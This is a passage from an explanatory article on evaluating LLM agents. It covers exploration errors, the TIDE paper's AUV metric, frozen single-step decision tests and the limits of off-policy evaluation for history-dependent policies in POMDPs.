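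Across 13 models, success was closely related to exploration errors (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale) and almost unrelated to exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). Exploitation may still matter, because an agent that finds few tasks has few chances to make exploitation errors, and in the last situation one bad move counts as both kinds of error.

The earlier *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead splits the reward an agent misses by cause. If a map contains 100 points and an agent discovers places worth 60 but collects only 45, it loses 40 points through poor exploration and 15 by failing to use what it found. By this kind of measure, most of the models tested explored no better than a random agent.

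Better record-keeping greatly reduced both kinds of error. Park and colleagues added a program that listed the visited cells, the unvisited cells within reach and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have worked out everything on the list from its history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Each success rate comes from only 27 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by a similar amount.

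In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search a canvas that they can see only in part. Gemini 3.6 Flash revisited places 16.3% of the time with a written record and 6.1% of the time with a grid map. But a map isn't always enough, since GPT-5.6 Terra still revisited places 46.1% of the time with one on a harder level.

### Scoring progress over the whole run

Two agents can have the same success rate even if one takes far longer. *TIDE* (2026) therefore measures the area under a curve that shows the share of tasks solved by each turn. If Pₜ is the share solved within t turns, and the test allows T turns, the score is

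AUV = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁) ÷ 2, for t = 0 to T − 1

AUV stands for "area under variation". Suppose two agents each solve 80% of tasks within ten turns. If the first solves them all on turn 2 and the second on turn 8, their AUV scores are 0.68 and 0.20.

The results below, scaled to 100, show why both measures are useful:

| Environment | Model | Success rate | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 62.9 |
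| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 59.0 |
| ALFWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 50.7% | 29.0 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4-32B | 37.9% | 29.0 |
| WebShop | gpt-oss-120b | 26.2% | 11.1 |
| WebShop | GLM-4-32B | 25.4% | 17.2 |

AUV combines speed and success, so it can't replace the success rate. In ALFWorld, gpt-oss-120b solved many more tasks than GLM-4-32B but took longer, and the two got the same AUV. AUV also depends on the turn limit, and it counts every turn the same, even though a customer might accept an extra question if it prevented a wrong refund.

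*TIDE* also measures how much of a run consists of repeated loops, and how the AUV changes when the agent can't see its earlier turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUV in ALFWorld dropped from 62.9 to 0.7 when it couldn't see them. In FrozenLake, where the agent can see the whole grid, Phi-4-reasoning scored 21.9 points higher without its history. Asking a model to summarize its history didn't reliably help. All four small models tested this way did worse in ALFWorld, and Qwen3-4B's AUV fell from 38.3 to 25.5.

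*PIPA* (2025), an evaluation protocol for agents that plan with a user, also models the task as a POMDP. It scores whether the agent completes the task and separately scores parts of its behaviour, such as how it tracks the state and uses its tools. Different agents did well at different stages, and users' satisfaction depended on the intermediate behaviour as well as the result. Scores like these could show that the agent handling Mei Davis's order in τ-bench found her account and read the order correctly, but failed when it didn't tell her she had to choose between a return and an exchange.

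### What frozen decisions are good for

Single-step tests are well suited to this kind of diagnosis because they are cheap and repeatable. Answering all 65,228 records cost $8.79 with JEV and $642 with GPT-6.1. The tests are repeatable because every model sees exactly the same states, although a model's answers may still vary between runs. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later, 96.3% were the same.

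A tester can also change only one fact. Li and colleagues edited customer records so that the company's policy required a different tool call. Four strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their tool call in only 22% to 57% of cases. This would be hard to learn from live conversations, because two conversations can diverge for many other reasons.

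Comparing many models on the same states can also show which decisions are hard. The 14 fast systems that chose the right action more than half the time all failed on the same 141 states despite answering every factual question correctly. If their errors had been unrelated, there should have been no such states.

Frozen states still have the same weakness as all recorded decisions, because the tested model's own choices didn't lead to them. In the simulators, the recorded runs came from expert programs, including versions designed to make mistakes, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle the results of its own mistakes.

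A frozen test doesn't show what happens after a wrong answer, either. In customer-service states where the user had just confirmed a change, GPT-6.1 sometimes wrote to the user again instead of making the change. The benchmark counts this as an error, but in a live conversation it might add only one turn. When Li and colleagues replayed wrong decisions in ALFWorld, 86% to 90% of them added at most one step. In TextWorld, 20% of the errors that followed a misread fact made the task impossible to finish.

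### Estimating a new agent's score from old runs

A tester with many recorded runs might hope to calculate how a new agent would have done, without running it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The simplest method gives more weight to runs that the new agent would have been likely to produce:

estimated reward = average of [ r × Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) ÷ μ(aₖ | hₖ) ]

Here r is a run's reward, π is the new agent's policy and μ is the policy that produced the recordings. At each step k, the ratio compares how likely each policy is to take the recorded action aₖ after the history hₖ. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know them.

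The method is correct on average, provided the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. But it needs a very large number of runs. Suppose each step has two possible actions, and the old policy chose between them at random but the new one does not. Only about one in 1,024 recorded runs of ten steps would match the new policy throughout, and about one in a million runs of 20 steps. If the old policy was an expert program that always took the same action in a given situation, the recordings contain no information about the alternatives.

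When the state is visible, a tester can evaluate a new policy better by combining parts of different recorded runs that pass through the same state. This is harder in a POMDP because the state is hidden. Even so, earlier work found methods that can evaluate a memoryless policy, which reacts only to the latest observation, from a manageable number of runs. These methods assume, roughly, that the recorded runs cover the beliefs and later outcomes that matter for the new policy.

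LLM agents use their history, so these methods don't apply to them directly. Zhang and Jiang (2025) proved in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* that the problem is much harder for policies that use history. In several settings, no "model-free" method (one that doesn't build a model of the environment) can give accurate estimates from a manageable number of recorded runs. More computing power wouldn't help, because the recordings don't contain enough information for such a method.

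The settings differ in whether the old policy used its history and in how much the observations reveal about the hidden state. In some settings, a single observation gives some evidence about the state, as each sound does in the tiger problem, while others require a sequence of observations.

Zhang and Jiang also show that a model-based method avoids the difficulty in some of these settings. It uses the recordings to estimate how the environment changes and what the agent would observe, then evaluates the new policy in that estimated environment. The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the candidate models. This is reasonable to assume for a small, well-understood system, but much less so for a bank's customers. A simulated customer is an informal model of this kind, and its errors affect the estimate in the same way.

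The designers of many of these tests have the environment's program, so they can run the new agent in it. They can take frozen states from the agent's own failed runs and test what information it had at each one. If the environment can restart from one of these states, they can also supply a missing fact or correct one action and see whether the agent then finishes the task.
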